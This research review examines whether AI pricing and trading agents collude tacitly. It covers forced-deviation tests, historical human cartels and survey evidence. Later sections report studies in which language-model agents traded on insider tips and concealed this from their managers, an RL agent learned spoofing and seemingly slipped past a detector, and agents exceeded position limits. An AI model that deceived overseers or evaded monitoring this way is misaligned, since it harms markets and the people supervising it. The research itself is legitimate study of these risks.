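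Even a complete log may not show which agent started a cartel. The best method that Ren and colleagues cite identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent, on a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs unrelated to trading. Agents can also influence each other outside the message channel. Ren and colleagues describe another experiment in which a rival changed how market data was presented, but not the numbers, and the other agent's pricing shifted.

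## Tests that separate enforced collusion from learned habit

Agents that fix a price by email leave a record of their agreement. Most evidence of collusion is less direct. Researchers observe that the agents earn more than the Nash profit and infer that the threat of punishment restrains them. A forced-deviation test checks that inference by making one agent defect in a copy of the market and measuring how its rival responds.

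Suppose two firms make similar products for $1 each and face 1,000 potential customers a day. Both charge $2 and each earns $333 a day, whereas if they competed, each would charge $1.47 and earn $223. One firm then cuts its price to $1.80 for a day, wins customers from the other and earns $421. If the rival keeps charging $2, the first firm gains $88 and could repeat the cut every day. If the rival copies the cut the next day, when the first firm is back at $2, the first firm earns only $237 that day, a loss of $96 that slightly exceeds its gain. The rival enforces the high price only in the second case, but prices and profits are the same in both cases until a firm cuts its price.

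Tran and Yu created both kinds of pair by training one small language model against two different opponents.

### The pricing game

The figures above come from a game that Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello used in 2020 to study Q-learning agents. Both firms set their prices at the same time. The first firm's share of the customers is

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1],

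where p₁ is its own price, p₂ is its rival's, and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The Nash price is $1.47, and the firms' joint profit is highest at $1.92, the price a monopolist would choose for both products.

A firm that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price when its rival does. Tran and Yu calculate that it matches 29 to 44 percent of the cut. A response is therefore punishment only if it is stronger than that, and it enforces the high price only if the original cut ends up losing money for the firm that made it.

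Calvano and colleagues found that their Q-learners settled on high prices and punished a firm that undercut. Tran and Yu repeated the experiment with 100 pairs, each trained for 2.5 million rounds. The pairs earned about 1.4 times the Nash profit. When one firm undercut for a round, its rival cut its next price by 1.3 times as much, and the defector lost money.

The Q-learners cut their prices by about as much when a rival *raised* its price as when it cut it, so they react this way to any departure from the prices they have learned. A manager protecting a cartel would have no reason to respond to a rival's price increase with a cut. Still, the reaction makes undercutting unprofitable, which is all that enforcement requires.

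Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later put language models, including GPT-4, into the same game. Each model saw up to 100 past rounds and rewrote its notes on its plans and insights every round. Prices again settled above the competitive level. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that this happened under different prompt wordings, although the wording affected how high prices went.

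According to Tran and Yu, Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from a correlation between a firm's price and its rival's previous price. Fish's team also relied on what the agents wrote and on runs that the team restarted with its own plans.

The correlation between a firm's price and its rival's last price is weak evidence that the firm is punishing price cuts. Tran and Yu ran Fish and colleagues' protocol with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and told it to care only about the current round, which left it no reason to punish. The correlation was still twice as strong as the one Fish and colleagues had measured for GPT-4. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it may have punished price cuts.

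### Forcing a defection in a copied market

Tran and Yu copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes. In one copy, they replace one agent's action for a single round, for instance with a 10 percent price cut. Both copies then run for several more rounds, and any difference in the rival's behaviour between them measures its response.

Language models choose their answers partly at random, so two identical markets could diverge even without a defection. To limit this, both copies use the same random draws. When the researchers copied a market without forcing a defection, the models they ran on their own servers gave the same answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls. OpenAI's models did so in 23 to 45 percent, because the company's service does not reliably reproduce the draws. This mismatch makes the results for those models noisier but does not bias them.

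Some tests are placebos, with agents that cannot collude because they have no rival or optimize only for the current round. If a placebo produces the same result as the real experiment, that result is not evidence of collusion.

Another check changes the market's scale. In the Kyle trading market, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, learned to order exactly one share per unit of the asset value it saw. When noise trading had a standard deviation of 2, the Nash order was 1.41 shares per unit of value and the cartel order was 1.06. The model's order of 1.00 therefore looked collusive, and it earned 15 percent more than the Nash profit. Halving the noise halves every equilibrium order but leaves the model's rule unchanged, so the same rule becomes far more aggressive than Nash. The model also traded the same amount when it had no rival.

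Finally, the researchers ran the test on agents that they had told to punish defectors. A larger Qwen model, instructed to defend the monopoly price, answered a price cut with a cut 1.7 times as large, and the defector lost money. The test also detected punishment by traders who could see each other's orders. When the traders could see only the total order flow, noise triggered their punishments so often that they were trading almost 40 percent more than agreed before anyone defected. Their response to a real defection was then too small to detect. The test correctly showed that the agreement was not being enforced, since defecting was still profitable, but it did not show that the traders were trying to enforce it.

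### What training teaches a pricing agent

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B to set prices by reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to similar situations, and training makes the more profitable ones more likely. The table compares the results with Q-learners and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which received only a prompt. Responses are scaled as if a rival had cut its price by ten cents. A firm maximising its current profit would respond to that by cutting its own price by about four cents.

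| Pricing agents | Profit (Nash = 1) | Rival's answer to a ten-cent cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 1.44 | 13 cents | No |
| LLM trained against itself | 1.05 | None | No, because prices are already near Nash |
| LLM trained against a copier | 1.50 | None | Yes |
| LLM trained against a cheater (first run) | 1.49 | 10 cents | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.14 | 10 cents | Unclear |

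Against copies of itself, the model learned to charge 50 cents above its cost, whatever its rival did. That is close to the Nash price when the cost is $1. When the researchers multiplied costs and customers' valuations by ten, the model still added 50 cents and earned about a tenth of the Nash profit.

The copier was a scripted opponent that always repeated the model's previous price. Undercutting it raised the model's profit for one round but led to larger losses afterward, so the model learned to keep its price high. Two copies of the trained model both charge $2, but neither reacts when the other cuts its price, so neither would face the punishment it learned to avoid. This happened in all three training runs.

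The cheater charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half the rounds. Only a costly price war would have stopped the cuts for a while, and the model never learned to fight one. It learned to copy the cheater's last price, which was immediately profitable because the cheater usually went back to a high price. Two copies of this model also charge $2, but each now copies the other's cuts, so a rule learned to exploit a cheater became a way to enforce a cartel.

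This enforcement was unreliable. Seven of nine training runs, which differed only in their random draws, produced pairs that kept prices high. A 10 percent cut lost money in four of those pairs, though only narrowly in two of them. In the other three, the two firms took turns being cheaper, which left the defector ahead. The remaining two runs produced pairs that undercut each other to cost or below. With so few runs, the true share of runs that produce enforcement could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. Cuts of up to 5 percent also generally escaped punishment and tended to be profitable, while cuts of 20 percent lost money.

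Tran and Yu paired a cheater-trained agent with a copier-trained one. Both charged $2, so a regulator looking only at prices could not have told them apart, but the test correctly identified which firm was enforcing the price.

The model failed to learn the price war because it hardly ever tried one. In each run, only 5 to 23 of its roughly 40,000 answers to the cheater were price wars. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war and rewarded the model for it, the model learned to respond with price wars in all four runs. But only one run produced copies that did so over a 10 percent cut from their usual price. Q-learners, which try every price at random, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs with thirty times as much experience as the model had, but in only one of 50 with a similar amount.

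Findings about Q-learners therefore may not carry over to language models. A language model starts training with strong habits, and it may never try a punishment that those habits rule out. Its habits could also make collusion easier, because a model that already tends to copy its rival's price needs little training to enforce a cartel.

### Models that receive only a prompt

Of the nine prompted models that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Qwen3-32B followed some cuts further than a profit-maximising firm would, but it did the same when told to ignore the future, so Tran and Yu did not count this as punishment.

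In the trading market, the prompted models and those trained in self-play showed no clear sign of punishing defections. Two of 140 tests found a significant reaction, and about three would be expected to by chance alone. The 24 tests in which traders saw each other's orders are the most informative, and none found a reaction. When a trader defected to the most profitable order, a typical one of these 24 tests could have detected a response about a fifth as strong as that of traders told to punish. In the remaining tests, traders saw only the total order flow, and even deliberate punishment was hard to detect.

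The prompted traders also earned no more than the Nash profit, so they had no cartel to defend. Many hardly changed their order size when noise trading changed. On a measure where 0 is Nash and 1 is a perfect cartel, the same pair of Qwen3-8B agents scored −5.1 in a market with little noise trading and 1.4 in one with four times as much.

### Price triggers in quiet trading markets

Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms for collusion among Q-learning traders: price triggers in quiet markets and a learning bias in noisy ones. Tran and Yu agree about noisy markets. Their Q-learners moved 86 percent of the way from Nash orders to cartel orders, yet when one agent was forced to defect, its rival did not react, and the defector gained 23 percent of a round's Nash profit. Agents that ignored future profits, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even less. The restraint disappeared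 when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not sent, using what those orders would have earned.

The studies differ on whether defecting is profitable in a low-noise market. Tran and Yu recreated a market like Dou and colleagues' and forced a trader to defect. On average, its rival traded more aggressively in the next round, while traders that ignored the future did not react. So both studies find a response that depends on valuing future profits. But the defector lost money in Dou and colleagues' experiment and gained about 1 percent of a round's Nash profit in Tran and Yu's.

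The response was also small. The Nash profit in this market implies that a competing trader orders about 167 shares for each unit of value, but the rival raised its order by only 0.41. The increase was statistically significant in three of five sets of runs.

The difference may come from how the two studies were set up. Tran and Yu's trading agents had a learning rate of 0.15, compared with 0.01 in Dou and colleagues' study, so a single unlucky round has far more influence on what an agent does next. Their agents also gained only 28 percent of the possible cartel profit, against about 75 percent in the earlier study, so they had less collusive profit to protect. Tran and Yu's result also does not explain why removing the last price from the agents' memory ended collusion in Dou and colleagues' market. The price-trigger claim is therefore plausible for Dou and colleagues' setup but not yet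 established for quiet markets in general. Repeating the forced defection while changing only the learning rate would help settle the question.

### What a one-round test can miss

Forcing an agent to deviate can reveal only the punishments that the particular deviation provokes. Tran and Yu made each agent defect for a single round and followed the language models for at most eight more. This test would miss a rival that tolerates one cut but punishes a week of them.

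The models trained in the study were small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and learned from about 100,000 rounds, compared with millions for the Q-learners. Each training session lasted only 16 rounds, which leaves little time for a long punishment to become worthwhile. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, traded with low reasoning effort and did not play the pricing game. These limits make the study more likely to miss enforcement than to detect it falsely, so its failure to find punishment in most language models is weak evidence about larger models or longer training.

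The test also requires a copy of the market. A firm can run the test on its own agent in a simulation, but a regulator cannot copy a live exchange and every trader's private software.

### Mixing agents and adding sellers

Nearly all of these tests pair an agent with a copy of itself, but rival firms may use different models and instructions. Keppo and colleagues tested such differences in the pricing game, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, and ran each combination ten times. Two agents told to value future profits charged 22 percent more than the Nash price. Replacing one with an agent told to ignore the future reduced this premium to 10 percent, and hiding the rival's past prices from one agent reduced it to 7 percent.

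Keppo and colleagues interpret these results as weakened collusion. But their own theory predicts no collusion between a patient agent and one that ignores the future, because the second agent always gains by undercutting. Something other than enforcement must then explain the remaining 10 percent, and it might also explain part of the original 22 percent. The researchers did not force any agent to defect. They call measuring outcomes the "only currently feasible diagnostic" for language models, but Tran and Yu have since shown that this view is too pessimistic, at least in simulated markets.

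A language model and a Q-learner did not settle on a shared price within 1,000 rounds. Prices stayed 2 percent above Nash when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8 percent above when it was still learning. The Q-learner had trained against another Q-learner, and its frequent price changes kept the language model from stabilizing prices. This is some evidence that agents trained separately may fail to coordinate, although 1,000 rounds gives a Q-learner very little time to adapt. A difference in size mattered less. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one charged 21 percent above Nash, but took more than twice as long to get there as two large models.

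Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. They report prices 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But they compare every price with $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, and the Nash price falls as more sellers enter. This table shows the benchmarks calculated from the game's formula.

| Sellers | Price in the experiment | Nash price for that many sellers | Difference |
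|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Four sellers thus charged about as much above the competitive price as two did. Five sellers charged a smaller markup and never settled on a shared price, and the $1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the final round. Adding competitors still seems to lower prices, but in this experiment it did not bring them down to the competitive level.

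Differences between agents reduced the markup by a smaller percentage when the agents used GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model. Two patient agents charged 57 percent above the two-firm Nash price, and mixed pairs charged 36 to 42 percent above it. A prompt telling both patient agents to avoid collusion lowered the price to $1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive level. Firms would have little reason to use such a prompt voluntarily.

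### Reading the agents' reasoning

An LLM agent can write out its reasoning before it acts, so a supervisor could look for collusion there. Lee and Park (2026) examined this idea in *Faithful yet Collusive*, using nine language models in the pricing game. They compared the causes each model named in its reasoning with the statistical links between its prices, sales and profits, and scored the match from 0 to 1.

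The score did not predict which models earned cartel profits. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 98 percent of the possible cartel gain and scored 0.68. GPT-5 earned 56 percent and had the highest score, 0.94. A supervisor who investigated only agents with misleading explanations would have passed over GPT-5. But nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Lee and Park measured collusion by profit, so it is unclear whether any of these models would have punished a defector.

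The paper's subtitle, which says that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect collusion", goes further than its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated its cooperative intent, so a supervisor could have found those statements by looking for them. A low score can also come from stable prices instead of misleading reasoning. In a run with three firms, Sonnet's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds, and few links between prices show up in a statistical test when the prices hardly move.

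Statements about collusion can also be false alarms. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. When two Qwen3-8B traders could exchange short messages, about 80 percent of the messages proposed acting together. But proposals to trade more outnumbered proposals to trade less, and a cartel of informed traders needs its members to trade less. None of the messages contained a threat. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own account last among kinds of audit evidence, below order logs and tests that rerun the agent.

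In one session with cartel-like prices, GPT-5.2's written plan contained a rule to match price cuts, and in the test the model matched them in full. Tran and Yu then restarted the session with the same history and plan, but told the model to care only about the current round. It followed only 40 percent of each cut, about what a firm maximising its current profit would do. A supervisor reading the plan would have found the same rule in both cases.

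## Evidence from real markets

Evidence from real markets is less direct than a forced-deviation test. It consists of surveys of the software that firms use, past collusion among human traders, a study of petrol prices and an unexplained pattern in order sizes.

### Who uses trading agents now

Large trading firms rarely let an RL or LLM agent choose and place trades on its own. They mostly use conventional algorithms, many of which now rely partly on machine learning. LLM agents do trade with real money, but the clearest examples are services for individual customers, often in crypto markets.

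The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, surveyed and interviewed several high-frequency trading firms in 2022. According to the AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, 80 to 100 percent of these firms' algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. In almost every case, a model used hundreds or thousands of inputs, mostly from the order book, to forecast a price a moment ahead. Hand-written code then decided how to trade, for instance by buying if the forecast was higher than the current price. Such a program cannot discover a price war by trial and error, because it learns only to forecast. The AFM found no reinforcement learning in the firms' trading algorithms, although most of the firms thought it promising.

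Of the 323 firms surveyed for the AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), 13 reported using reinforcement learning (RL) by the first half of 2025, or 29 percent of those that used machine learning. The survey covered all business uses of AI, so these firms may not have been using RL to trade. Of the 36 firms that trade with their own money, 26 used AI or planned to within a year, and about two-thirds of those 26 used it to tune the parameters of their trading algorithms. Tuning could teach a firm some of what an RL agent learns, though more slowly. For example, if a firm tries a wider spread for a week, earns more and keeps the wider spread, it has learned from its rivals' reactions.

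The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, asked practitioners among its members how they use AI. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026) reports that AI most often supplies inputs, such as forecasts of price or trading volume, to a larger system that does not itself use AI to trade. Practitioners knew of no fully autonomous trading system and of no direct use of generative AI in trading. The review's closest match to the simulations is a hypothetical scenario in which two dealers' RL agents make markets in the same corporate bonds.

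Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar account in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source for current use was the FMSB review, so the speech does not independently confirm the review's findings.

Financial firms show the same caution about LLM agents. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports limited use in autonomous trading and execution. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article based on a *Financial Times* report, says that 80 percent of the firms used AI agents, but only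 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10 percent expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2 percent is roughly two firms. The article also says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

An earlier Bank of England survey found that one in 50 uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The new figure is also one in 50, but it counts firms rather than uses, so the two figures do not show that the level of autonomy has stayed the same.

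Surveys outside the UK had similar results. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers worldwide in February and March 2026, and 55 percent had built AI into at least one strategy's investment process. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) describes the technology as "barely touching" trade execution.

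In November 2026, traders told the trade publication Risk.net that agentic trading was "a long way off", citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). But some managers are less sure. In another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, senior staff at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm name hedging, managing risk positions and bond trading as suitable for automation. It is unclear whether firms will soon prefer eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to ten traders.

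All of this evidence is self-reported, and firms have reasons to keep a profitable system secret. *FILS US 2026* (Barnes, 2026), a preview of a bond-trading conference, suggests that firms may be building more ambitious AI than they describe on panels. Firms' answers also depend on how a question is worded. The AFM learned that a firm might deny using machine learning in its trading but say yes when asked whether a model sets one of its algorithm's parameters.

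### Agents in crypto and retail markets

In September 2026 the US broker Robinhood introduced trading agents that run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Ang (2026) reports in *Who's trading your crypto?* that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late that month, about half a percent of the broker's 29 million users. Some of these customers may approve each trade, in which case they don't have a trading agent in the strict sense. The crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have added similar features. Ren and colleagues describe public arenas in which LLM agents compete with real or simulated money.

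Small accounts like these are unlikely to form a cartel. An agent that trades a few thousand dollars hardly moves the price, so it gains nothing by trading less. Herding is more likely, because many of the agents run on models from the same two companies. Herding can also happen without LLMs. In August 2007, many quantitative funds with similar positions lost money as they sold at the same time.

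Surveys of firms can also miss agents altogether. Ang cites the research lab Transluce, which found that AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on Quidax, a crypto exchange, on 19 and 20 September 2026. The trades failed.

### How Nasdaq dealers kept spreads wide

FMSB argues that the risk of collusion between AI agents is "in principle not different" from the risk between two human traders. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because human traders have coordinated in some of the world's largest markets.

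In the early 1990s, US share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, published by William Christie and Paul Schultz in 1994, compared 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, where competing dealers quoted prices, with 100 similar shares on the New York and American exchanges. On those two exchanges, quotes used the whole range of eighths. For 70 of the Nasdaq shares, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜.

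If every quote is an even eighth, the spread cannot be narrower than 25 cents. A 25-cent spread cost an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Christie and Schultz could not explain the missing odd-eighth quotes by trading volume or the other usual influences on spreads, and asked whether the dealers were colluding implicitly.

Sanford Grossman, Merton Miller and colleagues disputed the inference in *Clustering and Competition in Asset Markets* (1997), arguing that prices bunch at round fractions in competitive markets as well. But the dealers' reaction to publicity is hard to explain as an innocent habit. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to quote odd eighths much more often, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half, though the cost of dealing in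 them had not halved overnight. Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris later found that almost all the dealers in Microsoft and Apple had switched together.

The US Justice Department and the SEC published their own findings in 1996, after listening to recordings of traders' telephone calls. The Justice Department concluded that dealers followed a shared convention, already visible in the statistics, of quoting only in even eighths when their own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart. The recordings showed that rivals complained to traders who broke the convention, and that some refused to trade with them.

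Two features of the market helped dealers keep to the convention, even though some shares had dozens of dealers and cartels that large should in theory be fragile. Nasdaq displayed each quote under the dealer's name, so everyone could see who had broken the convention. Brokers also sent many orders to a favoured dealer as long as it matched the best price on offer. A dealer therefore had less to gain from undercutting the others, because it would win less business than in an ordinary price war.

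### The foreign-exchange chat rooms

Currency traders at large banks coordinated through private chat rooms, including one its members called "The Cartel". Much of this coordination concerned the 4 p.m. London fix, a benchmark exchange rate that many funds use to value their holdings. At the time, the fix depended on trades in a single minute around 4 p.m.

Suppose a client asks a bank to sell it €200 million at the fix, whatever the rate is. The bank buys the euros shortly before the fix at an average of $1.3000. If the fix comes out at $1.3010, the bank earns $200,000, so it gains by pushing the rate up while it buys. One bank's orders may be too small to do that reliably. In the chat rooms, traders told each other about their clients' orders, so those who wanted the rate to move the same way could combine their buying and keep opposing orders from offsetting it.

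Traders sometimes coordinated by not trading. The 2015 plea agreements of four banks in the United States described traders who withheld bids or offers that would have moved the rate against another member's position. An RL agent that holds back orders to protect a joint profit behaves similarly, although the bank traders agreed to do it and knew whom they were helping.

Investigators relied on more than prices to discover the scheme. Bloomberg News reported in June 2013 what dealers had told its journalists, and regulators then read the chat logs. According to the FCA, the misconduct at the banks it fined had gone on since 2008.

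### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

The best field evidence on pricing algorithms comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied how stations' profit margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a government database, so the researchers could follow prices almost minute by minute and subtract the wholesale cost.

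The database does not record which stations use the software, and neither the stations nor the suppliers published this, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

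Adopters might also differ from other stations in ways that affect their margins. The researchers therefore used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. A decision at head office makes adoption more likely across the brand, but should not depend on competition in one town.

The 2020 working paper reports that adoption raised margins by about 9 percent at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. The most informative results come from areas with exactly two stations.

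| Stations that adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline |
| One of two | No significant change |
| Both | 28% higher |

A 28 percent increase would turn a margin of 8 cents a litre into about 10 cents. If the software had raised margins merely by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors, but they did not. The timing also suggests learning, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

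The study gives stronger evidence that competition weakened than that stations punished rivals for cutting prices. No experiment cut one station's price to see whether its rival would punish it. Software that quickly matches every price cut could make undercutting pointless without learning anything, although the year's delay counts against that explanation. The adoption measure could also count a new pricing policy at head office as new software.

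Petrol stations, like the vending-machine sellers, know their rivals and can see each other's prices, so the result applies better to dealer markets than to anonymous exchanges.

### Odd digits in large orders

Traders on an anonymous exchange could still reveal their identity through the size of their orders. In the Risk.net podcast *Alvaro Cartea on collusion within trading algos*, Cartea, who co-wrote the tick-size study, says he and his colleagues noticed that the largest orders on one exchange always seemed to end in the same two or three non-round digits. An order might be for 1,000,037 units, for example, instead of a million. Cartea suspects that big traders use the digits to identify themselves so that other large players can avoid trading against them. In his data, the two biggest traders dealt with each other less than 1 percent of the time.

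The figure of under 1 percent does not by itself show that the two traders were avoiding each other. Cartea says that both post limit orders, which wait in the order book until someone accepts them. Two waiting orders do not trade with each other, so two firms that mostly post such orders would seldom meet. The figure would be strikingly low if orders met at random and each firm accounted for a fifth of all buying and a fifth of all selling, because the two would then be on opposite sides of 8 percent of trades. A fairer test would compare them with other pairs of firms that trade in the same way. The digits might also have an innocent purpose, such as helping a firm find its own orders in the exchange's public data.

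If the digits are a signal, they remove the anonymity that makes defectors hard to identify. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) warns that firms can signal their identity more easily when a few of them dominate trading. Cartea is more concerned that learning algorithms will learn to use the digits this way too. A model that takes order sizes as input could learn that certain digits predict how the other side will behave, without anyone programming in their meaning.

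### No confirmed case so far

As of December 2026, no case of collusion among autonomous trading agents in a financial market has been publicly confirmed. The AFM did not encounter tacit collusion in its 2022 study, and in its 2026 report it describes such collusion as a risk rather than something it has observed. One reason may be that large firms run few such agents.

The absence of a case is also weak evidence because collusion would be hard to recognise. Outside researchers usually see orders without names, so they cannot tell whether two wide quotes come from rivals or from the same firm, let alone whether an RL agent chose them. Regulators can see more. In the EU, firms' transaction reports include a code for the algorithm behind a trade, but the code does not show how the algorithm learned.

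Even with names, a regulator could not be sure that agents had colluded, because nobody knows what the competitive price would have been. The market maker who charged a spread of ten cents when one order in twenty came from an informed trader would have a competitive spread of twenty cents if one order in ten did. Two colluding agents might charge exactly that in the first market. A simulation's designer chooses the share of informed traders, but a regulator has to estimate it. The petrol researchers could subtract a wholesale cost, and Christie and Schultz had a pattern in the quotes that ordinary costs could not explain. US shares have traded in cents since 2001, so regulators can no longer look for that pattern.

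In the human cases, the decisive evidence was telephone recordings and chat logs in which traders discussed what they were doing. LLM agents might leave similar messages, but RL agents would not.

Few people have looked for collusion among trading algorithms in real markets. The AFM's 2022 study examined how algorithms worked inside each firm and deliberately left out how they interacted in the market, which is where collusion would appear. The regulator has worked with Oxford researchers on computer-driven trading since 2021. BNN Bloomberg's *Dutch Regulator Seeks Better Algo Testing to Avert Market Abuse* (2024) quotes one of its officials as saying that regulators "still have a lot to learn". A regulator with order data that identifies the traders could begin by studying software failures. If one dealer's algorithm goes offline or suddenly changes its quotes, the others' responses would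 provide a rough, accidental version of the forced-deviation test.

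## Evidence on agents and risk limits

Agents can often collude without breaking their risk limits, but limits can fail in other ways. An agent may break one by itself. Many agents may obey their limits and still crash a market by selling at the same moment. Two agents may exceed a limit because each expects the other to do so. Researchers have studied simultaneous selling and rule-breaking by single agents in some detail, but they have hardly studied joint breaches.

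### One agent breaks a rule

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated firm. The model received an insider tip, traded on it, and hid the tip when it reported the trade to its manager, though nothing in the prompt told it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which recounts the experiment, objects that this does not show an intent to deceive, because the researchers supplied the tip, the pressure and the manager, and the model continued the story. How often the model made the trade also depended heavily on whether its instructions encouraged profit or discouraged misconduct.

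A compliance officer would care about the illegal trade regardless of what caused it. The objection matters more for prediction, because the rate of misconduct measured under one set of instructions does not reliably predict the rate under another.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario under four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. It used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, all well behind today's best. The public recommendation was to hold a share, while the tip revealed a coming merger. Agents working alone traded on the tip in 35.4 percent of runs. In about nine out of ten of those runs, the agent concealed the reason in its report, and it nearly always kept concealing it when the manager asked directly. An automated judge classified the answers, so some may be misclassified.

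Newer models have done better on ordinary trading tasks. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 legitimate jobs in a simulated market, either buying 40 lots cheaply or quoting prices as a market maker. Software searched their orders for patterns typical of spoofing and for self-matches, where a trader's new order trades against one of its own waiting orders. In 1,680 sessions it found only self-matches. With no checks on its orders, Sonnet self-matched in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, and in 2 of 30 when the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions.

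A self-match looks like a wash trade, but a market maker can cause one by accident when it moves its buying price above its selling price. In all 240 rounds, Sonnet also refused to design a spoofing strategy that would escape detection. These results are reassuring about ordinary work, but they don't show how an agent would act when tempted, because neither job involved inside information or a threat. In Luo and colleagues' simulation, current models still broke some market rules.

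Some breaches are mistakes. In *LiveMACE* (2026), an evaluation of language-model traders, an agent could hold at most 15 percent of its account in any one cryptocurrency. When a rise in the price of ether took that holding over the cap, the agent sold just enough to return to 15 percent. It then ordered solana worth 15 percent of the account, and in the same round ordered the same amount again as if it held none, for a total of twice the cap. In another case, an agent wrongly reported that two holdings were over the limit.

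The agent exceeded the cap because it treated a maximum as a target and lost track of its own position, not because it had a motive to. Software that adds up positions would catch this. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) handles limits this way, checking every order against fixed rules outside the model. One rule caps the total bet on contracts that depend on the same event, since they can all lose money together.

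### Learning to spoof from profit alone

An RL agent can learn to manipulate a market because doing so is profitable, even though it has no instructions to misread. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) put a Q-learning trader into a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Ten of them were high-frequency traders that predicted the next price move from the balance of waiting buy and sell orders. The learner's reward was its trading profit minus a small penalty for each message it sent to the exchange.

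A restricted version of the agent, which could only buy at the current price, sell, or do nothing, earned about $400 a day. Byrd then let the agent also place bids slightly below the market price and cancel them. This made spoofing possible: the agent could buy shares, place large bids that made demand look strong, sell its shares after the high-frequency traders had pushed up the price, and cancel the bids. Nobody had steered it towards spoofing, yet its average profit rose to between $24,000 and $121,000 a day, depending on the size of the bids.

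Byrd had also trained a detector on the orders of an agent programmed to spoof. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector gave the unrestricted learner an average score of 0.76. A fixed spoofing strategy scored 0.84 and an honest one scored zero.

The profits are probably exaggerated because the high-frequency traders used a fixed rule and could not learn to ignore the agent's bids. The agent could also cancel its old bids and place new ones near the market price in a single action, which is most of what a spoofer needs to do. The experiment shows that an agent can find the strategy when it is profitable, but not how often this would happen on a real exchange.

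Byrd then used the detector during training to discourage suspicious sequences of orders. The agent's score fell below 0.1, and it still earned about $20,000 a day. Byrd concludes that it had learned to profit without spoofing. But the high-frequency traders still lost nearly fifty times as much as they had alongside the restricted agent, so the agent may have found a milder form of spoofing that the detector did not recognise.

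### Ten positions within their limits

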